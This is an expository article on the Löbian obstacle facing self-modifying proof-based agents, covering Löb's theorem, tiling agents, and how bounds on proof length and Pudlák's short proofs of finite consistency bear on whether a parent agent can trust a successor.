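# Whether limits on proof length let bounded agents escape the Löbian obstacle

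## What an agent must prove before it trusts a successor

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying agents. It arises for a program that takes an action only when it has a proof that the action serves its goal. Such a program needs this proof before it can build a successor or rewrite its own code. It could try to argue that the successor also acts only on proofs, that whatever has a proof is true, and that the successor will therefore serve the goal. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "has a proof" to "is true" whenever the two programs use the same formal theory. One proposed solution counts only proofs up to a fixed length, and whether it works depends largely on how long certain proofs have to be.

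The problem in this form goes back to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They model self-modification with "tiling agents", whose rule for acting approves the construction of further agents with the same rule and goal, without end, as tiles repeat across a floor. A successor is any agent that another agent builds, including a later, modified version of the original agent.

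Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use proofs because risk accumulates when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand rewrites would be about 63 percent. Testing on sample problems tends to leave this kind of risk, whereas the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first if the axioms are true. They have in mind changes that an AI makes to its code inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment, and they concede that their formalism is very far from how a realistic AI would work. In the discussion under the draft's announcement, one critic asked for an argument that the model is more than one of, say, 10^10 equally probable pictures of future AI. The reply was that even a formal model that does not apply directly lets people say exactly which property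 is still missing.

### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and a few rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is the statement proved. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short program can check one by comparing each formula with the axioms and rules.

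The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms specify how addition and multiplication work and allow proof by induction. Let T be the theory the agents use for their proofs, either PA or an extension of it. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the sentence φ. T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

The language of PA refers only to numbers, so it cannot mention proofs or programs directly. Kurt Gödel got around this in 1931 by assigning a code number to every formula and every list of formulas. Whether a given list is a correct proof of a given formula then becomes a question about two numbers, which a calculation can settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses Proof(p, x) for the arithmetical formula meaning "p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x". A formula φ is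 provable if some such p exists for it. The sentence stating this is usually abbreviated □φ, read as "φ has a proof in T", with no limit on the proof's length. Programs can also be given code numbers, so T can state and prove facts about what a given piece of code does.

T ⊢ φ is a statement about T, made from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence in T's own language, which T may prove, refute or leave open. Another such sentence is □φ → φ, called reflection, which says that φ is true if it is provable. Anyone who believes the axioms of PA will accept reflection for every φ, because sentences that follow from true axioms are true, but this does not settle whether T proves it.

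### A parent, a successor and two registers

A parent agent, A1, wants to build a successor, A0. Both have the goal G, a sentence about outcomes. A1 takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action achieves G. Building A0 is an action, so A1 must first prove in T that building A0 achieves G.

In a small example of the model, there are two registers, and the goal is for the numbers in them to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent that proposes to write 2 in one register and 6 in the other can prove in a couple of lines that this achieves the goal. Now suppose that A1 has not worked out which numbers to write and wants to leave the job to A0. A1 does not know what A0 will write, but it can find out how A0 works.

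So A1 reads A0's code. It finds a search for proofs, a checker, and an output stage that stays shut until the checker has accepted a proof that the proposed action achieves G. From this A1 can establish, in T:

For every action b: if A0 does b, then □(A0 does b → G).

What A1 needs is a statement without the box:

For every action b: if A0 does b, then G.

One inference would carry A1 from the code to the conclusion that it wants:

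□(A0 does b → G) → (A0 does b → G).

This is reflection for the sentence "A0 does b → G", which allows the step from "A0 proved it" to "it is true". It completes the argument. If A0 does b, then T has a proof that doing b brings about G. By reflection, doing b does bring about G, and since A0 does b, G holds.

A0 may find no proof and stay idle. A fuller version of the criterion therefore also allows actions after which nothing important happens, and A1 must prove separately that an idle A0 is harmless. This extra clause does not change the difficulty.

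A1 proves the statement "for every action b" at once, without going through A0's possible actions one at a time or predicting which of them A0 will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this a requirement, the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. If A1 could foresee each of A0's moves, A0 would hardly be cleverer than A1, and there would be little reason to build it.

In the register example, A1 knows that A0 writes x and y only if T proves that x + y = 8 and x · y = 12. A1 would like to conclude that the sum is 8 and the product is 12, an inference a person would make without noticing.

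### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Gödel had worked with a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and had shown that a consistent T does not prove it. Henkin's sentence H is the opposite case, with T ⊢ H ↔ □H, and it was not obvious whether T proves H. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it does. An earlier version of his note dealt with Henkin's sentence alone; the referee suggested the general form, which is now Löb's theorem:

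If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T proves reflection for Henkin's sentence H by construction, so H is a theorem. T proves reflection for any other sentence φ only when it already proves φ, so reflection lets it prove nothing new.

The proof relies on three facts about □, which Löb distilled from a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had drawn up in 1939:

- Necessitation: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. A proof of A is a definite finite object, and T can carry out the calculation that confirms it.
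- Distribution: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, one can write them one after the other and add B as the last line.
- Checking: T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is necessitation inside T. The sentence □A claims that a certain calculation succeeds for some number, and T can prove that, if there is such a number, T has a proof that records the successful calculation.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation line by line, using modal logicians' names, "Axiom K" for distribution and "Axiom 4" for checking. He also lists a further ingredient, a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians sometimes leave out because arithmetic always supplies one.

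The sentence L amounts to "if L has a proof, then φ", and it can be constructed without circularity. Let F(a) be the formula "if the formula with code number a has a proof once the numeral for a has replaced its variable, then φ". F(a) has its own code number, k. Replacing a with the numeral for k gives the sentence F(k), which refers to the formula with code number k after the same replacement. That formula is F(k) itself, so F(k) can serve as L, and T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

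Löb begins with an observation about L. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, by necessitation, and since L says that □L implies φ, T proves φ. This argument is simple enough for T to reproduce, so T proves □L → □φ. Here reflection for φ comes in and turns □φ into φ, which leaves □L → φ. But that is what L says. Written out in full, on the assumption that T ⊢ □φ → φ:

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
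2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution again.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by checking.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. T ⊢ L, from line 7 and the construction of L.
9. T ⊢ □L, by necessitation from line 8.
10. T ⊢ φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption is not used until line 7, so the first six lines hold for any φ. Each use of the three facts about □ produces a new and usually longer proof, but this does not matter here because □ sets no limit on proof length.

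At the referee's suggestion, Löb added a paradox in ordinary language that follows the same reasoning. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." If B is true, then A is true. But this is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Unlike most paradoxes of self-reference, the argument does not use the word "not". The paradox arises in ordinary language because we can always infer A from "A is true". In arithmetic, □ means "has a proof", so the corresponding step is to infer A from "A has a proof". This step is called reflection, and without it the derivation stops at line 6.

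Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, follows quickly from Löb's theorem. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* gives the derivation. Let φ be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which means that T has no proof of a contradiction. If T proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

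### Why the parent cannot approve its equal

The inference A1 lacks is an instance of reflection. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(A0 does b → G) → (A0 does b → G) only if T proves "A0 does b → G". A1 can thus rely on A0's proofs about b only if T proves this implication without assuming that A0 is reliable, and A1 needs this for every b at once. The Löbian obstacle is this inability of a proof-based agent to prove that a successor using the same theory reasons soundly.

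Suppose A1 wants to rule out A0 writing 3 and 5 to the registers, since these numbers have the right sum but the wrong product. A0 writes them only if T proves that 3 · 5 = 12. T also proves that 3 · 5 = 15, so a proof of the false equation would make T inconsistent. To exclude the action from A0's rule alone, A1 has to prove that T is consistent, which it cannot do by the second incompleteness theorem. A1 could instead run A0's whole search and see that it ends with 2 and 6, but then A1 has already done A0's work and does not need A0.

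The difficulty also does not depend on peculiarities of arithmetic. Ahrenbach reads the box as "the agent believes", following the logician Raymond Smullyan, who noted a complete parallel between reasoners who believe propositions and systems that prove them. Suppose that an agent draws the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it believes what it believes, and can consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then φ". Löb's theorem then holds for its beliefs. Many standard logics of belief add the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent comes to believe this axiom too, and it then follows from Löb's theorem that the agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach weakens the axioms to avoid this. An agent that acts on proofs in PA is less free to do so, because the three facts about □ are theorems about PA.

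A1 must decide whether to build A0 before A0 has proved anything, so it has to approve reasoning that it has not seen. Checking A0's proofs as they arrive would avoid the need for reflection, because A1 could verify a proof of φ line by line and would then have a proof of φ itself. But if A1 approved only proofs it had checked, it would have to remain present for as long as A0 runs, follow every argument, and limit A0 to A1's own speed. In self-modification, the successor replaces A1, so no parent remains to check the proofs.

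One could also add an exception to A1's rule that lets it build any agent that obeys the same rule. A1 would then build A0 because its code permits this, without proving that G will result. A commenter on the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft makes the general objection that a sophisticated reasoner should use rules of thumb because it believes they work, not because they are built into it.

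A subtler repair lets the standard of approval refer to itself: an action is acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. This is meant to let A1 adopt A0's verdicts without first inferring that they are true. But for any action b, the definition gives T ⊢ □(b is acceptable) → (b is acceptable), so by Löb's theorem T proves that b is acceptable. The rule therefore approves every action, safe or unsafe, for essentially the same reason that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable.

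### Trust that runs out

A1 can approve a successor A0 if A1 reasons in a stronger theory. A0 uses T_0, which is T, and A1 uses T_1, which is T_0 plus a reflection axiom for every formula. Under these axioms, if T_0 proves the sentence obtained by substituting any numbers into a formula, then that sentence is true. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the axioms concern proofs in T_0, not proofs in T_1.

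However, a parent needs T_2, which adds reflection for T_1, to approve the agent with T_1, and so on. Each successor must therefore use a weaker theory than its parent. An agent that starts with T_10 can approve a successor with T_9, which can approve one with T_8. After ten generations, an agent with T_0 faces the original obstacle and cannot approve a successor that reasons in T_0.

Starting at an infinite level does not change this. Let T_ω be all the theories T_0, T_1, T_2, … taken together. An agent with T_ω can trust each theory in the series but not T_ω as a whole. Its first successor must therefore use some T_n, where n is finite, and the countdown begins there. Logicians extend such series further with the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line of approved successors must also end.

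The successors can also prove less than their parents. A standard illustration is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. For each particular height, PA proves that the player beats every hydra of that height, whatever the strategy. It does not prove this for all heights together, but PA with reflection for PA added does. A parent with the stronger theory can thus use a general fact that its successor cannot prove, even though self-improvement is meant to produce more capable successors.

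Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the countdown, but they say these only partly address the underlying puzzles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of proof-based agents. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

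So far we have set no limit on proof length, although no real agent could read a proof of arbitrary length, let alone find one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose this idealisation deliberately, by analogy with chess. Someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is confused about the game and has no prospect of building a player with limited power. On this view, the limits of real machines are a complication to address later. But those limits may also help agents escape the Löbian obstacle, since Löb's theorem as it stands concerns proofs of any length.

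The proposed escape is to have the successor act only on proofs of at most n symbols. The parent then needs only bounded reflection, □_n φ → φ, where □_n φ means that φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols. T proves bounded reflection for every sentence φ and every given number n.

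## What changes when only proofs up to a fixed length count

Let A0's code contain a hard limit of n symbols. Its search never goes beyond that length, and its checker rejects any longer proof. A1 can read this in the code, so it can establish, in T:

For every action b: if A0 does b, then □_n(A0 does b → G).

To conclude that A0's actions achieve G, A1 now needs the step

□_n(A0 does b → G) → (A0 does b → G).

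This is bounded reflection for the sentence "A0 does b → G". Löb's theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem's premise uses □, which allows proofs of any length.

A1 needs this step for every b at once, and the limit helps here too. A proof ends with the sentence it proves, so a proof of at most n symbols cannot prove a sentence longer than n symbols. Only finitely many sentences have n symbols or fewer, so for all but finitely many actions b, "A0 does b → G" is too long for A0 to prove. T can establish this by comparing lengths. If T also proves bounded reflection for each of the remaining sentences, A1 can combine these finitely many proofs into one and conclude that every action A0 takes achieves G.

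### Why T proves every instance

Take any number n and any sentence φ. Either φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols, or it has none.

If T has a proof of φ, it can prove □_n φ → φ by adding a line or two to the end of that proof, since an implication holds whenever its second half does.

Now suppose that φ has no proof of at most n symbols. Then □_n φ is false, and T can refute it by brute force. Only finitely many strings have at most n symbols, so a proof in T can run the proof checker's calculation on each one, show that none is a proof of φ, and conclude ¬□_n φ. An implication with a false first half is true, so T again proves □_n φ → φ.

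In the example with two registers, A1 had to prove that T is consistent to rule out A0 writing 3 and 5. With a limit of 100 symbols, A1 only has to show that no string of that length or shorter is a proof of 3 · 5 = 12, which is a finite calculation. More generally, if φ is 0 = 1, bounded reflection amounts to the finite consistency statement Con(n), the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols derives a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not prevent T from proving Con(n) for any particular n.

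The argument does not assume that T is consistent or that its axioms are true. If T had a proof of some false φ within n symbols, the first case would apply, and T would prove □_n φ → φ by proving φ. So A1's proof that A0 reasons soundly is no additional evidence for T. But A1 acts on T's proofs anyway. To build A0, it needed a proof that its own rule would accept, and for a fixed n such a proof exists.

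### What listing costs

The second case produces enormous proofs. A string of 100 symbols is only a line or two of print, but if the language has 50 symbols, there are 50^100, or about 10^170, such strings. Shorter strings add about 2 percent. The proof must deal with each string, so it is longer than 10^170 symbols, whereas the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. For a limit of 1,000 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 candidates. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) makes the same point about finite consistency statements, where the number of potential proofs to check is exponential in n. Leaving out ungrammatical strings would shorten the list, but it would still grow exponentially.

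A1 would also have to go through every proof A0 could ever find, and list the result of each, before A0 had started, which defeats the purpose of building A0. If A1 itself can act only on proofs of up to 100 symbols, it cannot use this list to approve a successor with the same limit, because the proof would be 10^170 symbols long.

Listing therefore shows that a proof of bounded reflection exists, but not that any agent could use it. To escape the Löbian obstacle, an agent needs shorter proofs. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports much shorter proofs of finite consistency for PA and other theories, with length that grows only polynomially in n.

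### Where the derivation of Löb's theorem stops

If T is consistent, Löb's theorem fails when □_n replaces □. T proves □_n φ → φ for every sentence φ, including 0 = 1, so if the theorem still held, T would prove 0 = 1. At least one step in the usual derivation of Löb's theorem must therefore fail at a fixed limit, because of the lengths of the proofs.

Necessitation is the first of the three facts about □ to need a restriction. If T proves A, then T proves □_n A only when A has a proof within the limit.

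Distribution joins proofs of A → B and A into a proof of B. The mathematician Andrew Critch tracks the lengths of these proofs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If the two proofs have a and b symbols, the joined proof has a + b + c, where c accounts for the extra line. Two proofs of 100 symbols each give a proof of more than 200. B may have a shorter proof, but it is not guaranteed to have one within the length limit.

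Checking also adds length. A proof in T that confirms a proof of n symbols has to name it by its code number and record that each line is correct. Let e(n) be the length of the confirming proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a code number needs about 1.7 decimal digits per symbol, so the name of a 100-symbol proof alone has about 170 digits. Even the sentence to be proved can exceed the limit. Suppose A is an axiom of exactly 100 symbols. Its one-line proof just fits within a limit of 100. But the sentence □_100 A has to include A's code number, which also has about 170 digits, so □_100 A has no proof of at most 100 symbols.

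We can now repeat Löb's derivation with a limit. Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if L has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ", and assume that T ⊢ □_n φ → φ. By construction, T proves L → (□_n L → φ), with a proof of, say, a symbols. If n is large enough for this proof to fit, the next steps are:

- T ⊢ □_n L → □_{a+n+c}(□_n L → φ), by distribution.
- T ⊢ □_n L → □_{e(n)} □_n L, by checking.
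- T ⊢ □_n L → □_m φ, by distribution again, where m = a + n + e(n) + 2c.

In the original derivation, reflection for φ turned □φ into φ at this point. In the bounded version, reflection covers proofs of φ of up to n symbols, but the derivation has shown only that φ has a proof of up to m symbols, where m is greater than n. Reflection therefore doesn't yield φ, and the derivation stops.

If L has a smaller limit than the one in the assumption, m can stay within the assumption's limit. The step to φ then works, and T proves L. But the derivation next needs a proof of L that fits within L's own smaller limit, and this proof contains the proof of bounded reflection. It may fit if bounded reflection has a short proof in T, but not if T can prove bounded reflection only by a gigantic list.

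### The claim that bounded agents are exempt

Some people have concluded from the failure at a fixed limit that Löb's theorem does not matter for real agents. One such argument appears in the comments on the LessWrong post *agency and the unreliable autonomous car*. The post describes a car that can take a fast route and arrive at 1 pm or a slow route and arrive at 2 pm. The car goes through a list of sentences about the two routes, searches for a proof of each that is at most one million characters long, and stops at the first sentence it can prove. It then takes the route for which that sentence gives the earlier arrival.

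Suppose the first sentence on the list is "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3 pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2 pm". If the car finds a proof of this, it takes the slow route and arrives at 2 pm. The part about the fast route then counts as true in formal logic, because the car never takes that route. So if the car proves the sentence, it is true. The post uses Löb's theorem to conclude that the car does prove it and therefore takes the slow route.

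A commenter, JBlack, replied that "we can't apply Löb's theorem to this system anyway", because the theorem is about systems with proofs of unbounded length and the car only considers proofs of up to a million characters. The post's author agreed that the bounded case is "a bit more finicky" and pointed to Critch's paper, but had not looked into it much.

JBlack is right that the argument in the post has a gap, because it does not establish the premise of Löb's theorem. The theorem still holds for T, the theory in which the car searches for proofs, since the length limit applies only to the search and T still has proofs of every length. But the premise requires T to prove that the sentence is true if it has a proof of any length, and the car's code shows this only for proofs of up to a million characters. This bounded premise is also much weaker than it looks, since T can prove it for any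 sentence by listing all the proofs up to the limit. The car's case is special because T can instead prove it with a fairly short argument from the car's code. JBlack's objection therefore leaves open whether a theorem that took these lengths into account would apply to the car.

Critch once had a similar suspicion. His example was FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that the opponent cooperates. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, from the code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Two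 FairBots therefore cooperate, although each might seem bound to wait forever for the other.

In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch objected that this FairBot is not an algorithm, since no program can decide for an arbitrary statement whether it has a proof. A runnable FairBot would need a limit on proof length, such as 10^100. Such a program can show that a proof within the limit would make it cooperate, but Critch wrote that this "is not enough to apply Löb's theorem". He compared this to how infinite sets, unlike finite ones, can be the same size as one of their proper subsets. He suggested that perhaps "all this Löbian stuff won't actually manifest for bounded reasoners", but left this as a question for his readers.

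He answered it in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*. Several people had told him that they expected bounded agents to behave like unbounded ones, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "honestly a little suspicious". He then used a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length to prove that two bounded FairBots cooperate once their limit is large enough. He now concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

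His earlier post was right that the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply to a FairBot with a limit on proof length, but according to Critch's later result, such a program is still subject to Löbian effects.

### All limits at once

Up to this point n has been a given number, such as 100 or 10^100. T can also express the single statement "for all n, □_n φ → φ". This says that φ is true if it has a proof of at most 1 symbol, and if it has a proof of at most 2 symbols, and so on. Since φ itself does not mention n, this is the same as saying that φ is true if, for some n, it has a proof of at most n symbols. But every proof has some finite length, so "for some n, □_n φ" just means □φ. T can prove both steps:

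(for all n, □_n φ → φ) ↔ ((for some n, □_n φ) → φ) ↔ (□φ → φ).

The general statement is therefore ordinary reflection, so by Löb's theorem T proves "for all n, □_n φ → φ" only if it proves φ. If φ is 0 = 1 and T is consistent, T proves each of Con(1), Con(2), Con(3) and so on, but not "for all n, Con(n)". Similarly, in the hydra game, PA proves for each particular height that the player wins, but not that the player wins for all heights.

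T even proves that it proves every instance. Either φ has a proof of length at most n, which T can copy, or it has none, which T can verify by listing all the candidates. PA can carry out this argument for an arbitrary n, so T proves "for all n, □(□_n φ → φ)".

In *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic*, Verbrugge and Visser (1994) proved a result of this kind for a theory much weaker than PA, in which induction is available only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. They limited a proof's code number rather than its number of symbols. The listing argument can't be carried out in this theory, because the theory can prove that a function of the relevant kind always has a value only if the value is at most polynomially longer than the input, and a list of all candidates is exponentially long. Instead of the list, they used formulas that define truth for sentences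 up to a given length. Logicians also use such partial definitions of truth to obtain short proofs of finite consistency.

So T proves that each instance has a proof, but it cannot conclude that each instance is true. To do that, it would have to infer "□_n φ → φ" from "□(□_n φ → φ)" for all n. This inference goes from "has a proof" to "is true" with no limit on the length of the proof, which is the kind of step that A1 lacked.

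A1 can still face the Löbian obstacle when it does not know A0's limit on proof length. If A0's code contains the limit n, A1 needs only the instances of bounded reflection for that n. If A0 can choose or raise its limit while it runs, A1 has to show that every limit A0 might choose is safe. A known maximum, such as one set by the size of A0's memory, would be enough, because bounded reflection for a large limit also covers all smaller ones. Without any maximum, A1 needs the general statement that bounded reflection holds for every limit, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

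Proof lengths also distinguish the instances from the general statement. If T proved "for all n, Con(n)", it could prove any instance by substituting a number, and the proof would be little longer than the number itself. For Con(10^100), this would add about a hundred digits wherever the number appears. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) compares this with a lower bound due to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. If a consistent theory has finitely many axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic, every proof of Con(m) has at least m^ε symbols for large m, for some fixed ε > 0. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the number of digits in m, so the theory cannot prove the general statement.

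## How short proofs of bounded reflection are built

In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether a theory T can prove its own finite consistency, Con(n), with proofs of polynomial length, meaning that the number of symbols is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. He proved that the proofs cannot be extremely short. The logician Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that polynomial length is enough, although *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, his survey, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes it natural to guess that the proofs must be longer. In 1987 he lowered the bound further for some theories. His method never lists the candidate proofs, and with a small addition it gives bounded reflection for any sentence.

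### Which theories the bounds cover

*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) sets out the construction and measures a proof by its total number of symbols. Counting lines would give smaller figures, since a single line can hold a very long formula, but an agent has to read every symbol.

His theorem concerns sequential theories with finitely many axioms. A theory is sequential if it contains some basic arithmetic and can handle finite lists, meaning that it has an empty list and can extend any list by any object. For every such theory T there is a polynomial p such that, for each n, T has a proof of Con(n) with at most p(n) symbols.

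PA is sequential, but it has infinitely many axioms, because its induction principle is a template that yields a separate axiom for each formula. Pudlák's polynomial bound extends to PA, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (the usual foundation of mathematics), and other theories whose axioms come from templates of a certain kind. He writes the bound as n^O(1), which means n to some fixed power that he does not specify.

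The improved bound on proof length is linear, at most a constant times n. It holds only for sequential theories with finitely many axioms, so it does not cover PA. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* also states it only for proofs that may use Rosser's C-rule, which lets a proof name an object after showing that such an object exists. Pudlák's earlier chapter states the linear bound without this condition. An agent that wants the linear bound could replace PA with ACA₀, which has finitely many axioms and proves the same sentences of arithmetic.

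The bound stays polynomial whichever of the usual proof formats the agent uses, although the power of n may change. Translating a proof from one of these formats to another increases its length at most polynomially. A format without lemmas is an exception, because removing all lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials.

### Defining truth up to a given depth

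The simple argument that T proves only true sentences is that its axioms are true and its rules lead from true sentences to true sentences. Carrying out this argument inside T requires a formula of arithmetic that means "x is the code number of a true sentence". Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no formula does this for all sentences. If one did, T would prove that a certain sentence is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

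When proof length is limited, a weaker formula is enough. Let the depth of a formula be the number of levels of connectives and quantifiers in it. An equation has depth 0, and the goal "x + y = 8 and x · y = 12" has depth 1. Each level takes at least one symbol, so a proof of n symbols contains no formula of depth greater than n. Reasoning about such proofs in T therefore requires a definition of truth only for formulas of depth at most n. Let Tr_d be a formula that defines truth for formulas of depth at most d.

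For equations, T can define truth by calculation. At greater depths, Tr_d has to satisfy what logicians call Tarski's conditions:

- "Not A" is true if A is not true.
- "If A, then B" is true if A is not true or B is true.
- "For every z, A" is true if A is true whatever number z stands for.

The last condition requires Tr_d to cover formulas that contain variables. Tr_d therefore takes a formula and a list of values for its variables, so the theory has to handle lists.

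One could define Tr_1 from Tr_0, Tr_2 from Tr_1 and so on by copying the previous definition wherever the three conditions refer to it. The conditions refer to the truth of simpler formulas four times in total, so Tr_100 would contain 4^100, or about 10^60, copies of the definition for equations.

To avoid this, one rewrites each definition so that the previous one occurs only once. For example, "P(a) and P(b)" means the same as "for every z, if z = a or z = b, then P(z)", where P occurs once. This does not work directly if the definition asserts P in one place and denies it in another, as happens with "not A". Robert Solovay's solution is to define "x has truth value v" instead of "x is true", where 0 stands for true and any other number for false. One can then deny that A is true by asserting that A has a value other than 0. Every occurrence is now an assertion, so one can merge them all.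 The length of Tr_d becomes proportional to d if the definition reuses its variable letters.

T must also prove that Tr_d satisfies Tarski's conditions. It can do this one level at a time, using the same argument at every level with different formulas inserted. There are d levels, and the formulas have length proportional to d, so the whole proof has length O(d²). T can then prove, for any particular sentence ψ of depth at most d, that Tr_d holds of ψ's code number if and only if ψ.

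### From the axioms to finite consistency

T can now carry out the argument about true axioms and rules for proofs of at most n symbols, using Tr_n.

If T has finitely many axioms, it can prove separately that each one is true. For an axiom ψ, T proves ψ in one line and also proves that ψ is true if and only if ψ, so it proves that ψ is true. For logical axioms such as "if A, then if B, then A", T uses Tarski's conditions to prove that they are true for all formulas A and B at once.

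PA has far too many induction axioms to handle one at a time, so they need a different treatment. The induction axiom for a formula A states that if A holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then A holds of every number. PA can apply its own induction principle to the single formula "A is true of x", in which the code number of A is a variable. This one application shows that the induction axioms for all formulas A of the relevant depth are true.

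The rules of inference are easier. The main one derives B from A and "if A, then B". If both premises are true, then B is true by Tarski's condition for "if".

Let J(x) be the formula "every line of every proof of at most x symbols is true", restricted to proofs of depth at most n. J(0) holds because no proof has zero symbols. T can prove that J(x) implies J(x + 1), since the last line of a slightly longer proof is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, which are true. T can therefore prove J(1), J(2), and so on up to J(n). By J(n), if some proof of at most n symbols ended in 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true in the sense of Tr_n, and T could conclude that 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so it has proved Con(n).

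*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* attributes the polynomial bound to an exhaustive check of all shorter candidates with a partial definition of truth. This is misleading, because the definition of truth makes the exhaustive check unnecessary. The proof above is a general argument about what any proof of limited depth can establish, so it doesn't examine individual strings.

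In PA, limiting a proof to n symbols also limits it to axioms of at most n symbols. There are finitely many of these, so the proof uses only a finite part of PA. PA can prove that each of its finite parts is consistent, with no limit on the length of proofs in that part, because it has an induction axiom for J itself and does not need to stop at J(n). But it needs a new and longer proof for each larger part, and it cannot prove the single statement that all its finite parts are consistent.

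A theory with finitely many axioms has to rely more heavily on the length limit. The whole theory is one of its own finite parts, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that part consistent. It therefore cannot in general use induction to prove that J holds for all numbers. It can only prove J(n) for a given n, working up from J(0).

### Shortening the climb to n

Climbing one number at a time takes a million steps for n = 1,000,000. A shorter way uses the fact that J defines an initial segment of the numbers, called a definable cut: J holds of 0, of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, and of every number below any number it holds of. We can see from outside the theory that the cut contains every number, but T may be unable to prove this.

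Solovay found that T can define a smaller segment K that is closed under addition. Let K(x) mean "for every z, if J(z), then J(z + x)". Suppose K(x) and K(y) hold, and take any z for which J(z) holds. Then K(x) gives J(z + x), and K(y) gives J(z + x + y), so K(x + y) holds. From K(1), T can prove K(2), K(4), K(8) and so on by doubling. Taking z = 0 shows that K(x) implies J(x), so T also obtains J for each number it reaches. A further construction gives a segment that is also closed under multiplication.

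The theory also needs an efficient way to write numbers. Formal arithmetic traditionally represents 3 as SSS0, where S means "successor", so 1,000,000 takes a million copies of S. In binary it takes only 20 digits. A proof in T can process these digits one by one, doubling and adding each time, so it needs about 20 steps instead of a million. Pudlák shows that for a fixed segment the proof has length O((log n)²). J grows with n because it contains Tr_n, but the proof still needs far fewer steps than it would with the traditional notation.

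Binary notation is even more important for code numbers. Writing the 170-digit code number of a 100-symbol formula with copies of S would take about 10^170 symbols, so stating that the formula has a proof would take as many symbols as the exhaustive list.

The linear bound also depends on the fact that if a theory has an n-symbol proof of a contradiction, it has one whose depth is at most a constant times √n. So T only needs to define truth up to depth about √n. Proving Tarski's conditions up to depth d takes O(d²) symbols, which is O(n) when d is about √n. Ignoring constants, for n = 1,000,000 the depth falls from a million to a thousand, and d² from 10^12 to 10^6. Together with the shorter climb to n, this makes the length of the whole proof linear in n.

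### From finite consistency to any sentence φ

Con(n) covers only the sentence 0 = 1, whereas A1 needs bounded reflection for sentences such as "A0 does b → G".

Finite consistency implies bounded reflection for a sentence φ that would have a short disproof if it were false, such as a simple equation between given numbers. If such a φ were false but had a short proof, T would have a short proof of a contradiction, which Con(m) excludes for a suitable m. But if φ makes a claim about infinitely many cases or about the existence of some number, it may be false without T being able to disprove it. Finite consistency of T then does not imply bounded reflection for φ.

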